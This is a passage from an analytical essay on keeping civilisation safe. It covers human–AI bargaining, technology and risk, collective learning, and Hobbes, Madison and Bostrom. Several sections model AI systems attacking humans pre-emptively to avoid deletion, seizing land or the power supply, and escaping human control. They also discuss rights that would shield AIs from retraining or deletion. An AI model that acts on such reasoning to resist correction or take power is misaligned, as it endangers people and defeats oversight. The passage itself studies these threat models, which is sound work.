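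The second premise also has critics. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, explains why it expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that no single machine would decide the outcome, because hundreds of designs would form billions of competing firms, governed by markets and bureaucracies as people are now. Another replied that the machines might all be copies of a few models. Copies with the same goal would have nothing to quarrel about, so they would need no law among themselves, and people would have no existing law to protect them.

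### Giving machines something to lose

In this argument, Hanson says little about why machines would accept a shared law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) propose to give them a reason. They want the law to let sufficiently capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies already can.

Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner will want to retrain or delete it, and the courts and police will side with the owner. An AI that understands this has reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein model humans and AIs as two players. Each can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. The first number in each cell of the payoff table is the AIs' payoff.

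| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. Threatening the AIs with punishment changes nothing, because they already expect deletion.

A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose humans may still make the AIs work for them but must treat them better, so that an obedient AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, which yields 1,000, and humans still do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. This requires more than 4,000 to share, because the AIs must get more than 1,000 and humans must keep more than 3,000. The arrangement therefore fails if a one-sided attack is worth only 3,999 instead of 5,000. It is also hard to trust, because every improvement for the AIs leaves humans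 with less, and humans could later take it back.

Contracts between people and AIs benefit both sides. A court can enforce an ordinary sale, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine design, but a contract not to attack would be worthless because no court would survive a successful attack to enforce it. The AIs also need property rights, or someone could seize what they had earned. They need the right to sue as well, or people could force them into a bargain by threatening to destroy them.

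In the model, each side gains 3 from each sale. An attack gains the attacker at most 5,000 and ends all trade, so after 1,667 sales each side has gained more from trading than it could from attacking (3 × 1,667 = 5,001). Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the possibility that players value later gains less than present ones. They say that including it would generally only require more rounds.

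That is true only if the players are very patient. With a discount factor δ, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.999 it is worth 3,000, and no number of further rounds will make up the difference. The payoffs are only illustrative, but the general condition is

*g*/(1 − δ) > *A*,

where *g* is the gain from each round of trade and *A* is what a one-sided attack would bring. The more there is to seize, the more patient the players must be.

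Even very patient players might fight, because mutual attack is still an equilibrium. If one side expects an attack, it does better to attack too. Suppose that the future of trade is worth *V* to each side, and that each thinks there is a probability *p* that the other will attack. Trading is better when

(1 − *p*)*V* > 1,000*p* + 5,000(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to *p* < (*V* − 5,000)/(*V* − 4,000). If *V* is 5,001, a suspicion of one in a thousand is enough to start a war. At *V* = 6,000 the limit is 50 per cent, and at *V* = 10,000 it is 83 per cent. Peace therefore requires trade to be worth much more than the prize, or each side to trust the other almost completely.

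Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that both outcomes are stable, and they think this gives law a second use. Granting the rights publicly, before any crisis, would show that humans understood the gains from trade and meant to pursue them. Repeated small contracts could then build trust. On this account, the law helps by changing what each side expects the other to do, even if it changes nobody's payoffs.

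There is evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. Indian towns where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But the trading partners in these cases were all human, and none of them could have managed without other humans.

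*AI Rights for Human Safety* limits its claim to machines of moderate power. Weak machines are easy to control without rights, and if a machine could overpower humanity while losing almost nothing, rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." Giving rights to moderately powerful machines could still backfire if one used its earnings to become strong enough to do this. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They would also set penalties according to how much an offence helped a machine gain power, even if it had not yet done any harm.

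These restrictions may be sensible, but they conflict with Hanson's advice to treat everyone alike, because a law that forbids one group to have offspring or privacy clearly marks that group as different. Machines that later became dominant would inherit a legal system that already divided minds into two kinds. *Against Coercion* (2026) instead proposes that an AI should have inalienable ownership of its own weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and of the computers it needs to exist. That would make the AI more secure, but people would have less to sell it.

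### When land is worth more than work

Peace through trade requires people to have something that machines want to buy. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by hiring others. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. Doing the return herself would cost the lawyer $500 in lost earnings, so she hires the accountant.

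A machine can copy itself, so it may never be short of time, but it could be short of computer chips or energy. If chips are scarce, it might pay people to maintain its servers, because they can do that work without using chips. If energy is scarce, people compete with it for that energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that in that case the machine would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

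Even when the machine does want to hire people, it might want their land more. Suppose that a person's land, sunlight and other resources would be worth *r* a year to the machine, that it gains *w* a year by trading with the person, and that taking the resources by force would cost it the equivalent of *c* a year. If taking them ends the trade, force pays when

*r* > *w* + *c*.

Comparative advantage implies at most that *w* stays above zero. If *r* is 100 and *w* is 5, the person is safe only if the cost *c* is at least 95, and that cost has to come from law, resistance or the machine's own scruples. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* likewise concludes that trade benefits people who already have some protection but gives no extra security to those who don't. In its example, a machine has so much to gain that it would try to seize a person's resources even with a one in fifty thousand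 chance of success.

Colonial history has many cases where *r* was larger than *w*. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* gives the example of Europeans and Native Americans. Europeans could have become richer by trading peacefully and leaving Native Americans their land, but they could become even richer by taking it. The essay also observes that one group may respect another's ownership for a time and stop when their relative strength changes.

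Treaties often failed to protect Native American land. In the Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868, the United States set aside a large territory for the Sioux, including the Black Hills, and agreed not to acquire any of it without the signatures of three quarters of the adult Sioux men. An expedition found gold in the Black Hills in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877, although only about a tenth of the men had signed. The settlers who moved in had courts to protect their claims from one another. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the United States owed the Sioux compensation, but the ruling came a century after the land was taken and did not return it.

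This is strong evidence against assuming the third premise. The United States had working courts and a written agreement, and its citizens had good reason to want secure property among themselves, yet they did not extend the same security to a weaker people whose land they wanted. The case is weaker evidence about a society in which the two sides are thoroughly mixed, because the Sioux lived apart under separate legal arrangements, which Hanson advises against.

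In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one reader argued that machines much cleverer than any firm could strip people of their property within the accepted rules, using manipulative advertising, small print and lobbying. So the same law might cover everyone and still leave people with nothing, which undermines the fourth premise. A law against fraud is less use to someone who could never understand a contract than to someone who can understand it after careful explanation.

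Wages alone may not be enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which job to maximise total output, not what anyone earns. If machines can produce new workers on demand, human wages could fall below the cost of food. People would then lose the economic leverage they have today and would have to live off their property.

In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Guive Assadi proposes giving AIs the right to earn wages, make contracts and own the same kinds of property as people, such as land and shares. Assadi distinguishes this from Salib and Goldstein's proposal, in which AIs still want to employ humans. A case for property rights that doesn't depend on such jobs is closer to Hanson's retirement argument. It avoids the problem of low wages but depends more on the third premise, because machines would have to respect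 the property of people whose work they no longer needed.

War is wasteful, which gives the weaker side some protection even if its work is worthless. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20 per cent of all resources and that each side is equally likely to win. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that. If the machines were 99 per cent likely to win and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, they could expect about 98 per cent from fighting and would accept peace only if people kept less than 2 per cent.

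On Hanson's fourth premise, 2 per cent of a vast economy might be plenty. People could also try to make war more wasteful. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if machines attacked, which would hurt the machines much more than it hurt people. This helps only as long as the machines cannot disable the system first.

### An agent with no need to bargain

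MIRI expects machines to quickly become too capable for bargaining to help. It argues that nothing keeps AI near human ability. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, developers can add computing power far more easily than evolution can enlarge a brain, and AIs could improve their own design. MIRI also thinks a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals its makers did not intend. *The problem* (2025), a later version of MIRI's statement, holds that most goals a superintelligence might have would be very bad for people.

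*But why would the AI kill us?*, by MIRI's Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence wholly indifferent to people would have no lasting reason to trade with them, because at some point it could turn the matter in a human body into a better trading partner. It could also use the energy in living things, and if it harvested the sun's energy instead, the Earth would freeze. Leaving people alone would be a risk, because they might build a rival superintelligence. Horses became much rarer after the invention of the car, and many of the remaining ones exist because some people like them.

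If Soares is right about the machine's power, Hanson's second and third premises both fail. A machine stronger than everyone else combined doesn't need law to keep the peace, and nobody can force it to obey the law. Salib and Goldstein accept this for machines powerful enough to win with little loss to themselves, but they expect few machines to reach that level soon. So they and MIRI disagree mainly about how long machines would stay in the middle range, where they are powerful but can't win that easily.

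The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, guessed that killing people would increase a powerful machine's resources by only something like one part in a billion to one part in a trillion, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay the machine by perhaps a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend much more than that on wild animals and on gods they don't believe in. Even a slight preference for keeping people alive could therefore be enough for the machine to spare them.

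Soares answered that the essay was about a machine that did not care about people at all, and has argued that making a machine care even slightly is nearly as hard as solving alignment completely. If Christiano is right, people might survive under a machine that no law could restrain, but their survival would depend on its values, which Hanson had hoped they could largely ignore.

Law still has a part in Christiano's account. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at around 50 per cent, and thought the most likely cause was war between powerful AI systems, each grabbing resources to get ahead of the others. If the machines kept the peace among themselves, they would have much less need to grab resources quickly. Another reader pointed out that providing several superintelligent police officers for every human would take few resources compared with feeding that human. A society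 of machines could therefore protect people with very few resources, if it had any reason to.

### Rules that outsiders can check

In principle, machines that shared people's values would be better for people than machines that merely traded with them. A trading partner provides only what someone pays for, while an economy whose main goal was to please people would provide far more and would look after those with nothing to sell.

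It is hard to find out what a machine values. A beginner watching a chess grandmaster give up a queen cannot tell whether the move is brilliant or a blunder, but can tell whether it is legal. People control companies in a similar way. An inspector can measure what a factory puts into a river, even though nobody can establish whether its directors care about the river. The more capable a machine is, the harder it is to judge its aims from its conduct, so outsiders have more reason to ask for simple rules and to be able to check that it follows them.

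Only a machine's makers can choose its values, and everyone else has to trust their honesty and skill. Public rules let other people spot violations and object. But this helps little unless someone can still act on a violation, and a machine might obey every rule until it was strong enough to ignore them all.

Whether to rely on law or on machines' values therefore depends largely on how fast power grows and how widely it spreads. If one machine became more powerful than the rest of the world within weeks, only its makers would have influenced it, and its values would matter most. If capability grew over years and spread among many machines and people, others would have time to detect violations and enough combined strength to punish them.

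## Can knowledge and technology make a society safe on their own?

Some dangers, such as an asteroid on course for Earth, do not come from other agents, so no law or shared value can remove them. On 26 September 2022 NASA tested a way of pushing an asteroid aside. It flew DART, a spacecraft that weighed 610 kg at launch, into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by 33 minutes, from 11 hours 55 minutes to 11 hours 22 minutes. NASA had set a change of 73 seconds as the threshold for success.

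The impact changed the asteroid's speed by only about 2.7 millimetres per second. At that speed, an asteroid would drift about 85 km off course in a year, though orbital motion can multiply the drift several times. The Earth's radius is nearly 6,400 km, so astronomers have to find a dangerous asteroid years or decades ahead, and someone has to pay them to look. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, and NASA missed the deadline. European governments dropped a companion mission to DART in 2016 after Germany could not fund its part. The replacement, Hera, photographed the crater in November 2026, four years after the impact. Hirshleifer expected this kind of shortfall for best-shot dangers. Still, even the best-run space programme could not protect the Earth from an asteroid without knowing how to move one.

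### Problems that nobody has foreseen

The physicist David Deutsch (2005) thinks that whether a society survives any danger depends on "whether we create the relevant knowledge in time". He argues that, given enough matter, energy and evidence to learn from, people can do anything the laws of physics allow if they know how. Even a region of intergalactic space the size of the solar system contains about a million tons of matter, which Deutsch thinks would be enough for a space station full of scientists. He concludes that knowledge, not resources, limits what people can do, whether they live there or on a polluted Earth.

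Deutsch concludes that people can prevent a disaster cheaply only if they know it is coming, and that no precaution protects against a problem nobody has thought of. A society that puts all its effort into avoiding known dangers will therefore be helpless when an unknown one arrives. Similarly, medicine would achieve little if doctors only taught people how to avoid getting hurt. Being good at solving problems gives a society some chance against both known and unknown dangers.

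The weak point is the phrase "in time". A problem can be solvable under the laws of physics and still take people too long to solve. A disease that scientists could cure after thirty years of work may kill everyone in two. Deutsch's main example is also doubtful. He says in the talk that it was already too late in the 1970s to avoid harm from climate change, because the best science of the day predicted an ice age. But Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck later reviewed the climate papers published from 1965 to 1979 and found 44 that pointed to warming and only seven that pointed to cooling. Scientists had largely foreseen the problem, but governments did not act on their findings.

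The astronomer Martin Rees, who gave civilisation only a 50 per cent chance of surviving this century, debated Deutsch in *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (2015). He was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics. If he is right, people could have all the knowledge they need and still fail to use it.

### Is richer safer?

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky reached conclusions like Deutsch's from health statistics. Wildavsky (1980), in *Richer is Safer*, observed that between 1870 and 1970 nearly every increase in industry and wealth came with fewer deaths from accidents and disease. An Econlib article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky reports that tuberculosis killed 185 people per 100,000 a year in the United States in 1900–04, and 0.3 in 2003. Typhoid deaths fell from 27 to almost none, and deaths from all causes fell by about half. The article also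 cites an estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income does as much for the safety of a 45-year-old factory worker as removing every hazard from the factory.

The article contrasts two ways of dealing with risk. Anticipation means predicting a harm and preventing it, which requires people to know what will happen, how likely it is and how to stop it without making something else worse. Resilience means building up general resources, such as wealth, energy and knowledge, and using them to recover from whatever happens. The Wildavskys usually prefer resilience because it requires less foresight. They also object to the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against a serious threat without waiting for scientific certainty, because it doesn't account for the harm a ban can do. For example, banning a pesticide may save some people from cancer but make food more expensive for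 everyone.

A society can learn from a boiler explosion and build better boilers, but trial and error can't protect it from a disaster it doesn't survive. Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety*, accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. This exception to trial and error could cover most of the main dangers to civilisational safety.

The health figures also reflect both wealth and institutions. Typhoid nearly disappeared from American cities partly because they filtered and chlorinated their water, which took engineers, money and a public authority that could collect taxes and lay pipes. The Wildavskys themselves list "organizational capacity" among the resources that resilience requires. They also report that communist countries used two to four times as much energy and material as capitalist ones for each unit of output, and were many times more polluted. The communist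 countries had plenty of scientists and heavy industry, so the comparison supports better rules at least as much as more technology. Byrne and Martinez (1989), in *Ghastly Science*, mock the idea that any country can become safe by copying Western institutions, and the failed attempts to export the rule of law suggest that copying them is difficult.

### Why risk might rise and then fall

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that even if technology brings danger as well as wealth, faster progress usually makes a catastrophe less likely in the long run. In their simplest argument, each level of technology carries some yearly risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. If that risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later, whatever the pace of progress. If it does eventually fall, people who advance faster spend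 fewer years at the dangerous levels. Stopping would be the worst choice, because the risk would then never fall.

This argument gives no reason to expect the risk to fall. For that, Trammell and Aschenbrenner bring in a planner who can give up some consumption to make the world safer. The model has three main variables:

- *A* is the level of technology, which sets the most that society could consume.
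- *x* is the share of that maximum which the planner lets people consume, from 0 to 1. The rest goes on safety, for instance by banning a risky process or paying for disease monitoring.
- *δ* is the yearly risk of catastrophe.

They are related by

*δ* = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β,

where *k* is a constant, α is above zero, and β is greater than both α and 1. With α = 1 and β = 2, a doubling of technology doubles the risk if people go on consuming all they can. If they keep consumption where it was, *x* falls by half and the risk halves as well (2 × ¼ = ½). So new technology always makes the world more dangerous unless the planner responds, but it also provides the means to respond.

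In a poor society, people badly need extra consumption and the future they would be protecting is not yet very comfortable, so the planner leaves *x* at 1 and risk rises with technology. As people get richer, each extra unit of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. At some point the planner starts to cut *x*, and eventually the cuts lower risk by more than new inventions raise it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall in risk an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops.

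In this model, the risk falls fast enough to give civilisation a chance of lasting for ever only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a standard estimate, which means that when consumption doubles, one more unit is worth about 35 per cent of what it was before. They set today's risk at 0.1 per cent a year and economic growth at 2 per cent. The risk then rises for about another 25 years before falling, and the chance that civilisation never suffers a catastrophe is about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

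### How much depends on good policy?

The planner in the model always makes the best choice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the result can reverse without this assumption, using an example in which safety improves on a fixed timetable that technology cannot speed up. Suppose the yearly risk is *A* × *x*, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* falls as 1/(1 + *t*)² over time *t*. If technology grows slowly, as the square root of 1 + *t*, the risks of all future years add up to 2 and the chance of survival is e⁻², or 14 per cent. If technology grows as (1 + *t*) to the power 1.5, the rules tighten too slowly to offset the growth, so the sum is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

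The world also has many governments instead of one planner. Suppose ten equal countries each choose their own *x*, and each counts only its own people's losses. A country that holds back bears the full burden itself but lowers the world's risk by only a tenth as much as if all ten held back. With the same numbers as before, the countries start to hold back about 80 years later than the planner would, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ever drops from 65 per cent to roughly 10 per cent. The risk still peaks and then declines, because even a selfish country eventually becomes rich enough to hold back for its own people's sake. In this model, wealth alone provides some safety, but cooperation adds much more.

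Rivalry could make things worse. One reader of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that countries fund war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, and that this fear may persist however rich they become. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) accepts that the curve holds "unless some force, such as lack of coordination, prevents us" from spending on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who think governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes even by ordinary cost–benefit standards.

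The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different objection to a 2020 version of the paper. According to a summary of his paper, that version tied risk to how much people consume, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology itself. The 2024 version makes risk depend directly on technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers the objection.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner are less confident about dangers that come from inventing new technology rather than from living with existing technology. If each new experiment carries its own risk, faster progress may not change the total risk, because people run the same experiments either way. Faster progress could also increase the risk if running many experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another. In a newer version of their paper (2025), they nevertheless conclude that the rate of progress with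 the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high", at least if some risky technology already exists.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the same distinction to companies that build advanced AI. Slowing down could help if the extra time is used for safety research. Otherwise, each step to a stronger model would be just as dangerous, and people would live with the existing models for months longer. In Gan's scenario, full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control. If a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, and later whatever it can spare, the chance falls to 8 per cent, even if the research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose about 13 per cent of the value they would have got from AI services over five years. The figures come from the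 judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much such research reduces the risk. In this scenario, however, the order in which people learn things matters much more than the overall speed.

### Choosing technologies that favour defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to choose that order deliberately. In a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, he proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that make protecting easier than attacking. His examples include air filters and ultraviolet lamps that stop germs spreading indoors, faster vaccines, software that mathematicians can prove free of certain flaws, and tools that let readers attach corrections to misleading posts.

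The proposal changes how a society divides its capability instead of how much it has. The society that had 4 units protecting people and 6 endangering them could go from −2 to +2 by moving 2 units to defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that this kind of choice can matter more than the overall speed of progress. They suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that helps people engineer germs may reduce the danger of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down science overall.

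Buterin also has a political reason for favouring defensive technology. He hopes it could help small groups everywhere govern themselves, as mountains helped the Swiss by making their country hard to invade. People who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful ruler. His proposal is therefore partly an answer to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some future invention may make mass destruction so easy that only very strong government could prevent it.

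It is often hard to tell whether a technology will favour attackers or defenders. A vaccine protects the public against a germ, but it could also protect the soldiers of a country that planned to release one. A missile shield looks purely defensive, but it could make its owner feel safe enough to strike first. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone who could steer an asteroid away from the Earth could also steer one towards it.

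Someone also has to pay for protective technology. Clean air in a station protects everyone who passes through, so the station's owner gets only a small part of the benefit and will probably buy too few filters. Buterin has proposed new ways of funding such public goods. Although he is one of the best-known advocates of protection through technology, he also sees a possible need for strong institutions in an emergency. In a follow-up essay in 2025, he suggested that governments might then need the ability to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Chips would keep running only while several international bodies approved them each week.

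### When new knowledge exposes a weakness

Knowledge can also remove a protection that people already rely on. On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, pose no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST chose these newer methods, which use different mathematics, to withstand future quantum computers.

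Much of this supports the case for capability. The old methods were weak before anyone knew it, and an attacker might have found out first. The companies also quote the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The replacement is a good example of Wildavsky's resilience. NIST asked for proposals in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024 because it was worried about quantum computers, but its work turned out to protect against a danger from another source.

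AI has also helped to test the replacements. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that seriously weakens HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme. No working system depended on HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for machines to become good at breaking codes, because engineers were still choosing what to use next. He added that this assumes AI does not break all the hard mathematical problems on which the new methods could rely.

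Knowing a better encryption method protects nobody until people use it. Two computers can use a new method only if both support it, so a bank that upgrades its servers must still accept the old method from customers with old phones. An attacker may then be able to force a connection to use the old method. Attackers can also record messages now and decrypt them later, and switching afterwards does not protect those messages. Engineers therefore need one public standard and some confidence that others will adopt it at about the same time, much as the buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model need a common rule before they can act together.

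The response looked like an attempt to create that confidence. On 2 December, the US government called for a faster switch, and eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed it the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027. By then the first standards will have been public for more than two years. Inventing the protection was the capability part of the problem, and most of the remaining work is persuading a very large number of organisations to install it.

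### Where does capability come from?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich questions whether capability is separate from institutions. People are not much good at surviving on their wits alone, so they depend on techniques that have built up over generations and that no individual could have invented in a lifetime. Henrich calls a society's network of learners its collective brain. The more people there are, and the more they learn from one another, the more skills they can create and keep.

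In a 2004 paper, *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich modelled this process. In each generation, *N* people try to copy the most skilled person they know. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α, but copies vary, by an amount β, and a lucky few are better. The average level of skill then changes in each generation by about

−α + β(ln *N* + 0.577).

(These are not the α and β of the growth model.) Skill improves if *N* is large enough for the lucky copies to make up for the typical loss. That takes about 83 people if α is five times β, and about 1,670 for a harder skill, with α eight times β. A population that shrinks or loses touch with its neighbours may therefore lose its hardest skills first, even though nobody in it has become less intelligent.

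Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this in 2010 on ten island societies in the Pacific. They counted the types of tool each society used to catch fish and other seafood around the time of early European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types. Tonga, with 17,500, had 55, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. In their data, a population ten times as large goes with slightly under twice as many types of tool, and the pattern does not depend on Hawaii alone. Contact with other islands also seems to matter. Four of the five societies in frequent contact had more types of tool than their population would predict, compared with one of the five more isolated ones.

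Ten societies is a small sample, and the pattern has exceptions. The Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people and only 19 types of tool, while Yap had fewer than 5,000 people and 43. Results elsewhere are mixed. Mark Collard and colleagues found that environmental risk explained hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population did, but that population did matter in small-scale farming societies. The Pacific islanders farmed, so Kline and Boyd's result may not hold for hunter-gatherers.

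Henrich's best-known case is Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago, and perhaps 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Archaeologists have found bone tools in older layers but not in recent ones, and fish bones become rare about 4,000 years ago. Henrich argued that the Tasmanians had lost complicated skills because too few people were left to learn from.

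Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for the way they lived, and that climate and movement explain differences between toolkits better than population does. Giving up fish might also have been sensible if seals, wallabies and shellfish provided more food for the same effort. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues, including Collard, argued more generally that the models rely on unrealistic assumptions about how people learn and that the archaeological evidence for them is weak. Henrich and several co-authors answered that the critics had misunderstood the theory. One island with no comparison group can't settle the matter, especially since nobody can observe why its people stopped making a tool.

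An experiment by Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues avoids some of these problems. Students reproduced a picture with unfamiliar editing software and then passed on instructions to the next group, for ten rounds. Some students could learn from five predecessors and others from only one. Those with five predecessors improved steadily over the rounds, while those with one made little progress. Each round had the same number of students in both versions, so the total number of people taking part does not explain the difference.

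The evidence for the collective brain most strongly supports the claim that people become more capable when they can learn from many others. It does not directly show that good institutions are responsible. A large population might share knowledge through friendship and curiosity, and a powerful state with excellent laws might still keep its best research secret. But rules often determine who may learn from whom. Guilds used to punish members who revealed the secrets of their craft, modern universities reward people for publishing, and patents give inventors a reason to describe how their inventions work.

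Deutsch would accept much of this. His 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* credits the rapid growth of knowledge since the Enlightenment to a tradition of criticism, in which people may challenge any idea, including those of their rulers. Deutsch also shares Popper's view that good political institutions make it easy to remove bad leaders and policies without violence. He disagrees with advocates of precaution about how a society should use its freedom to learn, but he does not think knowledge would grow as quickly without that freedom.

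## Is one powerful guardian safer than many agents under shared rules?

Unlike Popper, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people were safer if they could not remove their rulers. His *Leviathan* appeared in 1651, after years of civil war. In the chapter *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, he wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He argued that even if everyone sees the advantage of peace, nobody can safely keep an agreement unless something makes the others keep it too. Without that, people rely on their own strength, and kingdoms try to weaken their neighbours for fear of invasion.

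Hobbes thought people could not protect one another for long without a ruler. He saw that the number of defenders they need depends on the strength of the enemy, much as the earlier threshold compares the strongest agent with everyone else. But he thought even a huge crowd would fail if each member followed their own judgement, because they would get in each other's way. In that threshold, *q*, the share of their power that people use to resist, would be close to zero. Even if they won a war together, he expected them to quarrel once they no longer had a common enemy.

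Hobbes's solution was for each person to agree with every other to hand over their power to one person or assembly, the sovereign, who would promise nothing in return. He argued in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, that if the sovereign held power on conditions, some subjects would eventually claim that the sovereign had broken those conditions. No judge would stand above both sides, so they would have to fight, which is what the subjects had wanted a sovereign to prevent.

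John Locke replied later in the century that this was like guarding against polecats and foxes by letting lions eat you.

### Rulers whom others can stop

Popper thought that philosophers since Plato had been wrong to ask who should rule. In *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), an essay for the German magazine Der Spiegel, he divided states by whether their people can remove a government without bloodshed. A government that voters can remove has a strong reason to keep them content, whoever is in office. Popper therefore advised people to honour institutions rather than individuals, according to the United States Studies Centre's *The writer who warned against rising authoritarianism*.

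This is different from wanting to spread power as widely as possible, which can make a bad government harder to remove. Popper preferred two large parties to many small ones. When several parties govern together, none is fully responsible, so voters get used to blaming nobody. A leader who has lost a majority can also stay in office by forming a coalition with a small party.

James Madison defended the proposed US constitution in *The Federalist 51* (1788). He thought elections were the main control on government but wanted others as well. He proposed to give the officials of each branch the means and a personal motive to resist the other branches: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." This works only if the branches are independent. Judges whose pay depends on the legislature, for example, are independent only in name. Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch,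 so he wanted to split it into two houses. He also expected the state and federal governments to check each other.

Madison also considered protecting minorities through a guardian, an authority independent of the majority, such as a hereditary king. He thought this precarious, because the king might side with an unjust majority or turn on everybody. He preferred a large republic with so many interests and sects that an unjust majority would seldom form. But he thought a badly balanced society might end up with a guardian anyway. If Rhode Island stood alone, he wrote, its majorities would oppress people so often that the same factions would soon call for a power entirely independent of the people.

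Popper's and Madison's methods take time. Voters have to live under a bad government before they can remove it, and rival branches have to notice an abuse before they can resist it. Hobbes's argument is therefore stronger if a single failure could be fatal.

### An urn with a black ball in it

Bostrom considers that possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

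To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too. Governments could not have removed all the glass and metal. Sooner or later people in many cities would have set off bombs, out of hatred, for ransom or from curiosity. In reality a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom thinks this was luck, since nobody knew in advance that a bomb would be so hard to build.

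The vulnerable world hypothesis states that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes practically impossible.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake.
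- People and states have varied motives. Many act from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be sure that it is false. He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

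| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | The bomb made from glass, metal and a battery |
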